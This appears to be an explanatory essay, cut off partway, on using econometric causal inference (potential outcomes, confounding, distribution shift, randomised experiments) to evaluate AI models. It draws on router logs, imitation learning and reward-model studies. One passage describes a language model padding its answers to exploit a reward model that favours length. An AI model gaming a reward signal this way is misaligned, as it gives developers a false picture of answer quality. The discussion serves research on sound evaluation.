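# Estimating how AI models behave in new conditions: experiments, instrumental variables and natural experiments

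## The question, the vocabulary and a worked example

An evaluation of an AI model measures what the model does under one set of conditions, including the prompts, the tools and the rule that decides which requests reach it. People then use the model under other conditions, and developers, auditors and regulators want to know how it will behave there. Much of this is a question of cause and effect. When a company gives a model new tools, or moves a class of users from one model to another, the evaluator wants to know how that change itself affects behaviour, apart from everything else that differed between the two situations. Econometrics, the statistical branch of economics, has dealt with the same problem since the 1930s, mostly using records of people who chose their own schools, jobs and training programmes.

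Two questions about AI models are often confused. The first is whether the relations a model has learned will hold in new conditions. A model that predicts loan repayment learns whatever regularities its training data contain, and some of these are spurious correlations, which are statistical associations that do not reflect the effect of one variable on another and can vanish when conditions change. A learned relation may therefore fail under distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. The second question is how a model's behaviour changes when someone changes the conditions around it. Here the AI model is the object of study, much as workers are for a labour economist. The mathematics is the same for both questions, since each requires a prediction under one probability distribution from data that a different distribution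 generated. An error would appear in the model's predictions in the first case and in the evaluator's conclusions about the model in the second.

### A router and its logs

Suppose a company runs two language models, one small and cheap, the other large and expensive. A router, which is a program that reads each incoming request, sends the request to one of them. The example is invented, and so is every number in it. Half of the requests are easy and half are hard. The outcome is whether the model completes the request within its instructions. The small model does so for 90% of easy requests and 50% of hard ones, the large model for 95% and 70%. To save money, the router sends the large model 90% of the hard requests and only 10% of the easy ones. Out of 2,000 requests, the logs then contain this:

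| Completed within instructions (invented) | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 95 of 100 (95%) | 630 of 900 (70%) | 725 of 1,000 (72.5%) |
| Small model | 810 of 900 (90%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 860 of 1,000 (86%) |

The large model has a higher completion rate than the small model on both easy and hard requests, yet it trails overall by 13.5 points. The measurements are correct, but nine-tenths of the large model's requests were hard and nine-tenths of the small model's were easy. If the router had sent all 2,000 requests to the large model, 950 + 700 = 1,650 of them would have been completed, or 82.5%. The small model would have completed 900 + 500 = 1,400, or 70%. The true average effect of using the large model is therefore +12.5 points, while the raw comparison gives −13.5. A manager who trusted the raw figures and moved all traffic to the small model would expect a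 completion rate of 86% and get 70%.

Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, use the same case to warn developers against judging a model's quality by logged averages. Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, point out that a real system's log records the outcome only for the model that handled each request, and that past routing policy determined which model that was. A similar problem arises in studies of class size. Angrist and Pischke (2010), in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*, recall the common finding that children in smaller classes do worse on standardised tests, even after researchers control for demographic variables. They suspect this is partly because schools often group struggling children into smaller classes.

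### Potential outcomes, estimands and identification

A potential outcome is the outcome a unit would have under a given condition, whether or not that condition occurred. The unit in the example is one request. Write A = 1 if the large model handles it and A = 0 if the small one does. Then Y(1) is the result the request would have with the large model (1 for completed within instructions, 0 otherwise) and Y(0) its result with the small one. The effect of the large model on that request is Y(1) − Y(0). The logs hold only

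Y = A·Y(1) + (1 − A)·Y(0),

which is one of the two. With software, an engineer can sometimes recover the other by running the same request through both models. Tsiourvas and colleagues call the result full-feedback data and doubt that companies can rely on it, because querying every model on every request is expensive and new models arrive too quickly for anyone to keep the records current. A replay also cannot reproduce a user who would have reacted differently to the other model's first reply.

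The estimand is the exact quantity an evaluator wants to estimate, and an evaluator can estimate several from the same logs. The average treatment effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the average over all requests, is the 12.5 points given above. The average treatment effect on the treated, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1], covers only the requests that went to the large model. Nine in ten of those are hard, so it is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 5 = 18.5 points. For the requests that went to the small model, the average effect is 6.5 points. Which of these invented numbers matters depends on the decision. A company considering retiring the small model needs the 6.5-point figure, because only the requests that now go to that model would switch. The 18.5-point figure is the relevant one for a company planning for an outage of the large model.

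Difficulty is a confounder in this example, a variable that influences both the supposed cause (which model answers) and the outcome. If the logs record it, the evaluator can compare the models among easy requests and again among hard ones, find +5 and +20, and average the two to get +12.5. That step rests on assumptions, which Tsiourvas and colleagues state for routing:

- The routing of one request does not alter the outcome of another.
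- Among requests with the same recorded features, the choice of model is unrelated to the potential outcomes. Economists usually call this unconfoundedness, and many statisticians call it ignorability.
- Every kind of request had some chance of going to each model. This is overlap.

The unconfoundedness assumption is the most likely to fail, because a real router may respond to features of a request that the logs don't record. Overlap is easier to check. It depends on the propensity, which is a unit's probability of getting the condition it received. In the example, a hard request had a 0.9 chance of going to the large model and a 0.1 chance of going to the small one, so overlap holds, but only weakly. If the router had sent every hard request to the large model, the logs would contain no results for the small model on hard requests, and we could not compute the 20 points.

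Identification means showing that stated assumptions and unlimited data would determine the estimand uniquely. Estimation means getting a good figure from the finite data at hand. Suppose the company had logged only the model and the outcome. Two different worlds could have produced those logs. In the invented world above, the effect is +12.5 points. In the other, all requests are alike, the router chooses a model by coin flip, and the large model completes 72.5% of its requests while the small one completes 86%, so the effect is −13.5 points. Two million more log entries would make the two completion rates more precise but would not help the evaluator tell which world produced them. Frauen and colleagues give a parallel case from model evaluation. If the only scores come from an AI judge that favours long answers, judging more examples makes the biased figure more precise but does not recover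 the true effect.

In *Causality and Econometrics*, Heckman and Pinto (2022) complain that researchers often fail to separate three tasks. In their scheme, an analyst first defines the hypothetical comparison, then works out whether data on the whole population would reveal it, and only then turns to a real sample.

### Three kinds of shift

Machine-learning researchers classify new conditions by which part of the probability distribution has changed. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track what students know, starts from the two ways of factoring the joint distribution of the inputs X and the outcome or label Y: P(X, Y) = P(Y | X)P(X) = P(X | Y)P(Y). Each kind of shift changes one factor and leaves the other factor in that product unchanged.

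In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. For the router, covariate shift would mean a larger share of hard requests, with each model's rates on easy and hard requests unchanged.

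In label shift, the outcome rates P(Y) change while P(X | Y) stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls this prior probability shift and describes its difference from covariate shift as subtle. The difference is easiest to see when the outcome comes before the input. For example, suppose a monitor reads transcripts for signs that a model broke its instructions. Label shift occurs if breaches become twice as common but look the same in the transcripts.

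Concept shift, or concept drift, is a change in P(Y | X) while P(X) stays the same. For example, if a company tightened its definition of "within instructions", the same requests would arrive but more of them would count as failures. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* rates this as perhaps the hardest of the shifts to adapt to, because P(Y | X) is what a supervised model is trained to estimate.

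These labels depend on what the analyst puts into X. Suppose the company in the routing example replaces its router with a coin flip, while the models and requests stay the same. If X records only which model answered, P(X) does not change, because each model still gets half of the requests. But the large model's completion rate rises from 72.5% to 82.5% and the small model's falls from 86% to 70%, so this is concept shift by the definition above. If X also records difficulty, the same event is a covariate shift, because the four rates of 95, 90, 70 and 50% stay the same and only the mix of models and difficulties changes.

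Here the question about learning and the question about behaviour involve the same error. A predictor trained on the model column alone would have learned that the large model goes with failure, and its predictions would be wrong on the day of the coin flip. The manager with the raw averages would be wrong for the same reason.

### How economists came to the problem

According to Heckman and Pinto, the original purpose of econometric policy models was to plan for the years after the Second World War with data from the Depression. Nobody could assume that old correlations would last. *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (Haavelmo, 1944) put this difficulty in terms of probability. It described an economy as a system of equations, later called structural equations, for what people and firms do, what technology permits and what holds by definition. One chapter covers how far such relations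 stay constant when the structure around them changes. Another covers systems that several sets of parameter values satisfy equally well, so that the data yield no unique estimate. In the usual example, an observed price and quantity may be the single point where the supply and demand curves cross, which is not enough to determine the slope of either curve.

In a later discussion, printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Haavelmo suggested that what stays constant between the past and a new economic regime may be the value of a parameter, rather than the expected value of y for a given x. Another contributor to the volume found this unclear and asked what the right-hand side of the simplest equation, y = βx, could be except the expected value of y for that x. The routing logs seem to support Haavelmo. Expected completion given the large model is 72.5% under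 the old router and 82.5% under the coin, but the effect of the large model on a hard request is 20 points under both. The expected value and the causal relation give the same answer only if the unrecorded influences on the outcome have the same average effect at every value of x.

For decades economists dealt with those unrecorded influences mainly by adding control variables and refining their models. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, checked that practice against the results of a randomized experiment. In the mid-1970s the National Supported Work Demonstration, an American programme, offered disadvantaged people a guaranteed job for 9 to 18 months. Its administrators randomly assigned qualified applicants to the programme or a control group. The estimated gain in later annual earnings was 851 dollars for women and 886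 for men, in 1982 dollars. LaLonde then set the control group aside and built comparison groups from national surveys, as an economist without an experiment would have to do.

Comparing the female trainees with one large survey group gave a raw earnings difference of −3,363 dollars. Adjusting for age, schooling and race changed it to −2,650, while comparing earnings growth instead of levels gave +3,578. With all the observed controls, the estimate was 536 or 1,041, depending on whether the controls included welfare receipt. In 1975, before the programme, the women in the survey group had earned 7,788 dollars and the trainees 895. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, add that goodness-of-fit tests gave little help in picking the models that agreed with the experiment.

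Later results were somewhat more encouraging. In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba took a subset of the men with longer earnings records, discarded the survey men who did not resemble the trainees, and came close to the experimental figure. Imbens and Xu have since rerun the comparison with modern estimators and found that the estimators mostly agree once the groups overlap. They also ran placebo tests, which estimate the programme's "effect" on earnings from before it began. That effect must be zero, but the estimates generally do not support unconfoundedness. The estimators therefore agree on the adjusted difference between the groups, but it remains open whether that difference is the effect of the programme.

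Angrist and Pischke count LaLonde's study as a landmark in the turn that followed towards research design, which means arguing from the circumstances that some source of variation in the cause is unrelated to the confounders. Randomised trials create such variation on purpose. Natural experiments, in which circumstances rather than a researcher assign conditions in a way close to random, sometimes provide it too. For instance, Chicago scheduled the demolition of public housing in a way unrelated to the characteristics of the projects and their residents, which let an economist study the effect of living in public housing. Critics object that researchers who look for clean designs end up with good answers to minor questions. Angrist and Pischke say this worries them little, but an evaluator has some reason to take it more seriously, because there may be no clean design for studying the deployment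 that matters.

### Notation and the order of work

Economists, statisticians and computer scientists use different notation for these ideas. One example is the average completion rate if the large model handled every request. Statisticians write it as E[Y(1)], in potential outcomes notation. Computer scientists who follow Judea Pearl draw a graph of causes and write E[Y | do(A = 1)]. Economists who follow Haavelmo write an equation for the outcome and fix A at 1 inside it. All three methods give 82.5% in the example, while ordinary conditioning, E[Y | A = 1], gives the 72.5% from the logs.

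The choice of vocabulary matters. Heckman and Pinto note that the do-operator deletes the equation for how units came to receive their condition, which makes the effect on the treated awkward to express. They object more broadly to potential outcomes, arguing that the approach works well for evaluating an existing policy where it already operates, but poorly for explaining mechanisms or forecasting a policy's effects in a new environment. Robert Lucas's 1976 critique also concerns this forecasting problem. Their objection is serious for AI evaluators, who mostly want to forecast behavior in new environments.

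Potential outcomes are still the better starting point for a case like the router. They focus on how requests came to reach each model, which is where the raw comparison failed, and Frauen et al. and Tsiourvas et al. already use them for routing. Their drawback is that an evaluator who applies a result to a new setting has to add assumptions about mechanism that the notation does not supply.

The evaluator first states the estimand, which specifies the requests, the outcome and the two conditions to compare. The evaluator then looks for variation that sent comparable requests to different models for reasons unrelated to how those requests would have turned out. The kind of variation available largely determines the design. A company that can randomise runs an experiment, and a router that already made some choices at random leaves usable logs. A rollout date or a cut-off score may serve as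 a natural experiment. If none of these is available, there may be an instrument, a variable that changes which model answers, affects the outcome only through that change and is unrelated to the confounders. Estimation starts only after the design is settled. The resulting estimate applies to the requests and period studied, and applying it to another deployment, which the literature calls transport, requires further assumptions that the evaluator has to state and defend. If the assumptions are too weak to give a single number, the evaluator reports the range of values consistent with them and the data.

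## Why a good fit on a very large dataset can mislead

A few million more log entries would not correct the misleading gap between the router's two models. A short derivation shows why and gives the size of the remaining error.

### A bias that does not depend on sample size

Suppose that an outcome Y depends on a cause X through the equation

Y = α + βX + U,

where β is the change in Y when somebody raises X by one unit and leaves everything else alone, and U stands for all the other influences on Y. An analyst records X and Y, knows nothing of U, and fits a straight line by least squares. As the data grow without limit, the slope of that line approaches Cov(X, Y)/Var(X), the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. Substituting the equation for Y gives

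Cov(X, α + βX + U)/Var(X) = β + Cov(X, U)/Var(X).

Economists call the last term omitted-variable bias. It is zero only when X and U are uncorrelated, and it does not depend on the sample size. The random scatter of the estimate shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, but the scatter is centered on β + Cov(X, U)/Var(X) rather than on β.

For the router, X is 1 when the large model answers and 0 when the small one does, so the slope is just the difference between the two completion rates. The average causal effect is +12.5 points and the slope is −13.5, which leaves a bias of −26 points. (U has to absorb the fact that the effect is larger on hard requests, but the arithmetic is the same.)

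A second invented system is simple enough to follow the error all the way through. Let A, U and e be independent variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

X = A + U,
Y = X + U + e.

Raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit, so the causal slope is 1. U is the confounder. Since Var(X) = 2 and Cov(X, U) = 1, the regression slope is 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. The prediction errors also have a variance of 1.5, so with a million rows the slope's standard error is √(1.5/2,000,000), or about 0.0009. The analyst would report a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.498 to 1.502, and the true effect would be more than 500 standard errors below the estimate.

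### Why ordinary testing does not catch it

Machine-learning practitioners usually check a model on held-out data, rows they set aside before training. This detects overfitting, where a model has memorised chance patterns in the training rows, but not confounding, because the held-out rows come from the same source and are confounded in the same way.

In the invented system, a prediction with slope b has an error of (1 − b)X + U + e. With the causal slope of 1, the error is U + e, which has variance 2.0. With a slope of 1.5, it is −0.5A + 0.5U + e, which has variance 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5. An analyst who picks the slope with the lower held-out error will pick 1.5, and more data will make the analyst more confident in that choice.

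That choice is correct for predicting Y in another row from the same source, because a high X is evidence of a high U and the steeper slope uses that evidence. It becomes a mistake when someone sets X, because X then carries no information about U. The table gives the mean squared error of each slope under three conditions.

| Condition (invented) | Slope 1.5 | Slope 1 (causal) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training, X = A + U | 1.5 | 2.0 |
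| An experimenter sets X at random, with variance 2 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| The confounding reverses, X = A − U | 3.5 | 2.0 |

The causal slope has the same error in every row because its error doesn't involve X. But it scores worse under the training conditions, which are the only ones an ordinary test covers. Some methods described in a later section, such as anchor regression, are designed to give a value between the two slopes.

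A more flexible model would not help either. If A, U and e are normally distributed, the best possible prediction of Y from X is 1.5X, so a neural network of any size would converge to the same line. A system in which Y = 1.5X + V, with V independent of X and of variance 1.5, would generate exactly the same joint distribution of X and Y, but its causal slope really would be 1.5. As with the two worlds behind the router's logs, more records would not show which system produced the data.

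### Why more varied data need not help

Collecting data from many places can average out the quirks of any one of them, but a model fitted to that data can still mislead. Suppose 90% of people want ice cream on sunny days and 10% on other days, whatever they are wearing, and more people wear shorts when it is sunny. A model predicts whether each person wants ice cream using only whether they are wearing shorts, not the weather.

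In the first town, 80% of the records of people in shorts come from sunny days, so the model learns that a person in shorts wants ice cream with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. In a cloudier town, where only 20% of the records of people in shorts come from sunny days, the correct figure is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%. The model's estimate is 48 percentage points too high there, even though people's taste for ice cream is the same in both towns.

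If the developers pool data from the two towns, with equal numbers of people in shorts from each, the model learns a rate of 50%. That is 24 points too low in the first town and 24 too high in the second, even though the new data came from the town where the model had failed. In general, the learned rate is a weighted average whose weights depend on the weather in the data the developers happened to collect. It will be right in a new town only if people there wear shorts in the same mix of weather as in the training data.

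Adding columns to the dataset can help even when adding rows doesn't. With a label for the town, the model could learn 74% and 26% separately, but it would have no figure for a third town. With the weather recorded, it could learn 90% and 10% and apply them anywhere people have the same tastes. Shorts still wouldn't cause people to buy ice cream, so a seller who trusted the correlation and handed them out at random would waste the money.

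### Causal confusion in systems that act

The shorts model fails when it is used in another town. A system that chooses actions can cause such a change in conditions itself, because its actions alter the data it later receives.

The standard early account is *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019). They studied behaviour cloning, in which a model learns to act by predicting what an expert did in each recorded situation. In their example, a car's dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Drivers who are braking usually keep braking for a moment, so the light predicts braking very well in the recordings. A network that sees the whole dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. This fails on the road because the light stays off until the car has begun to brake. An identical network that sees the same images with the dashboard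 masked has to learn to brake in response to a pedestrian in front of the car, and it drives well.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two control tasks (MountainCar and Hopper) and three Atari games (Pong, Enduro and UpNDown). For each, they trained one policy on the normal observations and another that also received the previous action, either as an extra input or as a number drawn on the screen. Both policies used the same network and demonstrations, and both reached near-zero error on held-out expert data. When the policies had to act, the one that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other, or never did. In Pong, it scored lower in the game despite having a lower held-out loss.

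Researchers deliberately added the extra inputs in those tests, so the tests don't show how often the problem arises by itself. As evidence on that question, de Haan and colleagues cite earlier results from a simulated driving environment based on the video game *GTA V*. A policy that saw the car's past positions predicted held-out expert driving better than one that did not, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). But it drove much worse, scoring 145 against 269 on distance, with 2.94 interventions against 1.30 and 6.49 collisions against 3.38. The spread around the collision figures is wide, and the comparison does not isolate the reason for the worse driving. Still, causal confusion would produce this pattern, in which extra information improves a model's test score but makes it worse at its task.

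Their remedy was to train one network to represent many policies, each relying on a different subset of the inputs. They then found the right subset by running the policies and recording the rewards, or by asking an expert what to do in situations where the policies disagreed. Both methods require new data from interventions, because the original recordings were not enough to choose among the policies.

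### Cues that hold only in the training data

Confounding makes the wrong model score higher on a held-out test. In other cases, a training procedure can return many different models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, called this underspecification. In one experiment they trained 50 copies of an image classifier and changed only the random seed, which fixes such things as the starting weights. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied far more on images that the researchers had artificially corrupted. A developer who trained one copy and tested it only on ordinary images would not know how well it handled corrupted ones.

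In a well-known case from medical imaging, a cue that was useful in the training data was almost useless elsewhere. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays pooled from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pooling made the training set larger and more varied, but it also made the hospital a strong predictor of disease, because about 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against about 1% of the NIH images. On new images from the same two institutions, the network reached an AUC of 0.931. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen image with the disease gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.) On images from a third institution, its AUC was 0.815. Networks could tell which hospital system an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, and ranking the pooled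 images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

The cue can be too slight for a person to see. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play 3D video games by imitating people. Early versions had strong test scores but played poorly, and the researchers traced this gap to image processing. The training videos had gone through lossy compression, unlike the live frames, and the training code and live system resized images with different functions whose results looked identical. Making the resizing consistent and randomly varying the training images reduced the gap. Unlike the driving policy with the brake light, this model may have attended to the right objects, but its inputs had changed in a way that the test did not cover.

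### Spurious correlations in reward models

Language-model developers face the same problem when they train on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a reward model to predict which answer a person would choose. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This second step is an intervention because it deliberately changes the answers to raise the score.

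For example, if complete answers tend to be long and people choose complete answers, a reward model can achieve good accuracy by scoring length. The language model can then get a higher score by padding its answers. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) lists other correlations that researchers have documented, including a preference for answers that agree with the user's stated views and a reliance on certain keywords.

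In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) ran a controlled experiment to measure how much damage a correlation of this kind does. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which each answer has one score for truthfulness and another for following instructions. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and generated preference labels from it. The reward models were trained only on the text and the labels. The researchers selected examples to vary the correlation between the two qualities in the training data, then tested each model on new examples with the same correlation and on examples where the correlation was negative.

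| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The ordinary test figure drops by only 1.7 points from the top row to the bottom, while the figure under shifted conditions drops by 6.7 points. A developer who ran only the ordinary test would miss nearly all of that larger drop. The natural correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the third row is close to normal practice.

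Kobalczyk and van der Schaar say that this is a statistical difficulty, not a failure of identification. Even at a correlation of 0.9, the data contain some answers that are truthful but ignore the instructions, and unlimited data would contain enough of them to separate the two qualities. A larger dataset can therefore solve the problem in principle. It cannot help in the system with slopes of 1.5 and 1, because the missing variable is absent from every row. Much of the disagreement about scale is about which of these two problems a given failure resembles.

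Their other experiment is closer to true confounding. In a widely used set of preference data, people who judged answers for helpfulness mostly wrote requests for assistance, while people who judged for harmlessness wrote provocations. The judge's objective therefore influenced both the prompt and the choice of answer. Using a version of the data with synthetic labels for the missing combinations, the researchers varied how often prompt and objective matched. When they always matched, so that overlap failed, all three reward models did well on matched cases but had an accuracy just under 55% on mismatched ones, not much better than chance. Accuracy rose when the training data included mismatched examples. A network designed to ignore the type of prompt did better still, particularly where the confounding was strong, but all the models had access to each judge's objective, which a company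 with ordinary user feedback rarely has.

Ng and colleagues ask when a developer could recover the legitimate influences on preference from such data. They prove that if the spurious attribute, such as length, has been measured, a model can recover the features unrelated to it, provided the attribute has a rich enough influence on the rest. But this method treats everything that is statistically dependent on the attribute as spurious, so it might discard completeness along with padding. Without a measurement, they rely on differences among labellers. Each labeller's reward must depend on all the legitimate features, and no spurious feature may influence every labeller. The second condition limits how much a more diverse group of labellers can help. If they all like long answers for no good reason, no statistical method can separate that liking from a real preference, however many labellers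 there are.

### The dispute about scale

Around 2022 some AI safety researchers used these points to argue that scaling up offline training, meaning training on data collected in advance, may leave a model causally confused however large it becomes. Developers train most of a language model's abilities by minimising its average prediction error on a fixed collection of text. The model learns to use any correlation that lowers this error, including spurious ones when relevant causes are missing from the data. More data of the same kind does not remove these correlations, as the shorts example shows. When the model then acts in the world, its actions create situations in which the correlations no longer hold. The researchers presented this as a possibility, and they thought confusion more likely to prevent a model from reasoning with human concepts than from becoming highly competent.

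This argument applies to text generation. In the training data, the earlier sentences in a document were written by people who often knew more than the text reveals, so a confident claim is evidence about the facts. When the model writes the document, its own earlier sentences are not evidence of this kind. If it treats them as though they were, one early mistake can make later mistakes more probable. The model has set these sentences itself, like X in the second row of the error table, so the correct prediction differs from the one that fits the training data.

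#### What the replies establish

Text differs from ordinary observational data because it includes reports of experiments, explanations of mechanisms and textbooks on why correlation is not causation. Most people who know that the moon causes tides learned it from reading. In the invented system, a single document stating that an experimenter raised X by one unit and Y rose by one would supply causal information that a million rows of X and Y lack. But text covers only effects that somebody has studied and written about, which excludes how a new model will behave with a new set of tools. A model can also answer a question about confounding correctly and still rely on the wrong features when nobody has asked about confounding.

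Another reply appeals to compression, which favours the true causal structure when the data reveal the confounder but need not otherwise. The argument is that predicting text well means compressing it, and that spurious patterns are supposedly shallow, so models should move towards the true causal structure as they improve because it accounts for the most data in the least space. In the invented system, however, if only X and Y are visible, the wrong slope compresses the data better than the causal one. Assuming normal distributions, it saves ½ log₂(2.0/1.5), or about 0.2 bits, per row, so its advantage grows with the dataset and reaches about 200,000 bits over a million rows. If U is also visible, a model can predict Y as X + U, which gives the causal coefficient on X and an error variance of 1.0, compared with 1.5 for the wrong slope and 2.0 for the causal slope when X is used alone.

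The case for scale therefore depends mostly on a third reply, that a large network can infer variables nobody recorded. A model with no weather data might infer the weather from mentions of sunscreen, the month and the city. This seems plausible, and it is the best reason to expect improvement with scale, because bigger models with more context should find more of these clues. To see its limits, suppose the model sees U plus independent noise instead of U itself. If the noise has variance 1, the coefficient on X drops from 1.5 to about 1.33. If the noise has variance 0.1, it drops to about 1.08. Better clues bring the coefficient closer to its true value, but more rows with clues of the same quality do not.

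Defenders of the original argument add that a network trained on fixed data may guess at hidden variables with no way to check which guess is right. Gregor Mendel inferred hereditary factors he could not see, but he did so by crossing pea plants himself. One of the main questions in the dispute is whether a model needs to run its own experiments or can rely on published ones.

The argument also concerned only offline training. The essay *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* accepts much of the diagnosis but is optimistic, suggesting that developers have been scaling the wrong thing. A model that interacts with users has to predict what follows when it acts, P(X | do(A)), but from a static dataset it mostly learns which things tend to occur together. Training on the results of the model's own actions would supply the missing data. Reinforcement learning, which developers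 now use a good deal, has this form. It breaks the correlations that the model's actions affect during training but does less for others, and if the reward comes from a confused reward model, it can reinforce the confusion. Fine-tuning on fresh data has a similar weakness, because a model may only swap the old spurious correlations for those of the new dataset. A later section covers a theorem that agents able to cope with enough different shifts must have learned a causal model, but the theorem does not show that training on a fixed dataset produces such agents.

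#### Evidence from a scaled imitation model

The most direct recent evidence for optimism comes from Yue and colleagues' game-playing model. They had more than 8,300 hours of human play and trained models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 6% to 100% of a fixed subset. They were concerned with the form of causal confusion that de Haan and colleagues had induced in Atari games, where a policy copies the previous action instead of responding to the screen.

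The researchers began with a small version of the brake-light problem. The input recorded whether there was an obstacle and whether the brake light was on, along with three columns of random noise. Networks with more layers learned faster to brake for the obstacle and ignore the light. A network with no hidden layers made no progress, although such a network could in principle solve the task. For the large models, the researchers replaced about half of the video frames with frames from other scenes in the same game, kept the record of past actions unchanged, and measured how far the predicted actions shifted. They called this measure the causality score. It rose with model size and dataset size, except at the smallest dataset, about 30 million frames.

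This is evidence that scale can reduce one kind of causal confusion, but it does not rebut the argument about hidden causes. In the small problem, the cause is visible and the demonstrations show only correct behaviour, so the rule "brake when there is an obstacle" predicts every action perfectly without using the light. A bigger network learns this rule sooner, which helps here because the best-fitting rule is also the causal one. In the shorts example and the system with slopes of 1.5 and 1, the two rules differ, so faster learning would only produce the wrong rule sooner.

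The causality score is also narrower than its name suggests, because it measures only whether the predictions depend on the images, not whether they depend on the right part of them. A driving model that braked in response to a light visible on the dashboard could score very well. Yue and colleagues observe that the score keeps rising after a model has begun to overfit, and they advise reading it together with the test loss. Human judges did prefer the play of the larger models, which is reassuring about their performance but gives little indication of the reason for it. The training was also not purely offline, since just under 1% of the annotated data came from sessions in which the model played and a person took over when it got stuck. Such corrections are known to help with the shift that an imitator's own mistakes create.

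#### Evidence from agents that can experiment

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 language models on a problem in which the obvious correlation is misleading. Each model had to design a drone by distributing protection among seven components. It could send out up to 200 drones in at most ten batches before submitting a final design, which the researchers then tested on 1,000 drones. In one family of scenarios, a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone, so drones with broken antennas survive more often. Because the models could inspect only survivors, they saw many broken antennas. Strengthening the antenna therefore seems sensible, but it reduces the drone's chance of survival. In another family, hidden electromagnetic interference affects both the altitude at which drones fly and whether they fail, so altitude appears to affect failure when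 it doesn't.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged a 68.0% survival rate over the 14 scenarios. Random designs reached 52.0%, and the optimal designs reach 78% to 85%. Removing survivorship bias from the data raised the average for models that could experiment from 63.8% to 72.5%, so the bias accounts for a good part of the shortfall. The written explanations were worse than the designs, with only 5% to 7% of sessions earning credit for causal reasoning.

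Giving the models more computation for reasoning did not consistently improve their results. GPT-5.5 reached 66.8% on its normal setting, 67.8% on a higher one and 65.4% on the highest. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 58.7% without extended reasoning and 59.1% with it. Chen and colleagues describe all these differences as within one percentage point, but the drop at GPT-5.5's highest setting was larger. Their reading of no reliable effect is still reasonable, because the spread in each model's results is 4 to 10 points. These results don't show the effect of training scale, because the comparison varies how long a model reasons while holding the trained model fixed, or nearly so. The newest models in the test have since had successors.

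The result is mainly evidence against the claim that reading about causes is enough. Writing about statistics often covers survivorship bias, and these models could presumably define it if asked. Yet most did not apply it to drones, even with a budget for experiments that would have revealed the bias. This evidence is limited because other language models graded the explanations, and their agreement on causal reasoning was only moderate. A model might also reason well and write a poor report. But the designs, which do not depend on the graders, show similar failings. In about three quarters of the antenna sessions, the model tried no more than two values for at least one component. In about a tenth, it found the right setting for the antenna and then submitted a much higher one. In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 got 70% survival with the best antenna setting and then abandoned it.

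The few sessions with sound causal explanations offer some evidence that understanding matters under new conditions. Among designs that had survived 75% to 85% of the time during exploration, those with a sound explanation did 3.0 points better in the final test, and the rest did 4.5 points worse. Citing data or experimental results in the report made no such difference. This comparison is observational, so sessions with good explanations may have differed in other ways.

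No experiment described here varies how many clues to a hidden confounder the data contain, which is the point in dispute. A direct test would train models of increasing size on datasets with a known hidden confounder and differing numbers of clues to it, then set the supposed cause at random. If the error under random assignment fell with model size when clues were plentiful but did not change when they were absent, each side would be right about some datasets. The noisy-indicator calculation suggests this result, but it rests on a regression with two columns, which is very different from a large network trained on text.

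## Randomised experiments on the conditions a model faces

The company with the router could trust its raw averages if a coin decided which model handled each request. Each model would get about the same mixture of easy and hard requests, and about the same mixture of everything else, including features that nobody recorded. In symbols, the coin makes A independent of Y(0) and Y(1), so

E[Y | A = 1] = E[Y(1) | A = 1] = E[Y(1)],

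and the same holds for A = 0. The first step only replaces the logged outcome with the potential outcome it reveals. The second step fails in the original logs, where difficulty influences the routing. Under the coin, the difference between the averages estimates the true average effect of 12.5 points, with a standard error of about 1.9 points for 1,000 requests per model.

With random assignment, the evaluator doesn't need to identify or measure the confounders. But the experiment estimates only the average effect of the two conditions as implemented, for the requests it included. Implementation is the main difficulty with language models, because a condition is usually a piece of text, and it is hard to change just one thing about a text.

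### Running the same prompt twice

A language model that keeps no memory between conversations starts each one from the same state, so an evaluator can run a prompt under one condition and then run it again in a new conversation under the other. Each prompt then serves as its own control. A trainee in a job programme can't serve as their own control in this way, because someone who has been through the programme can't go back and skip it.

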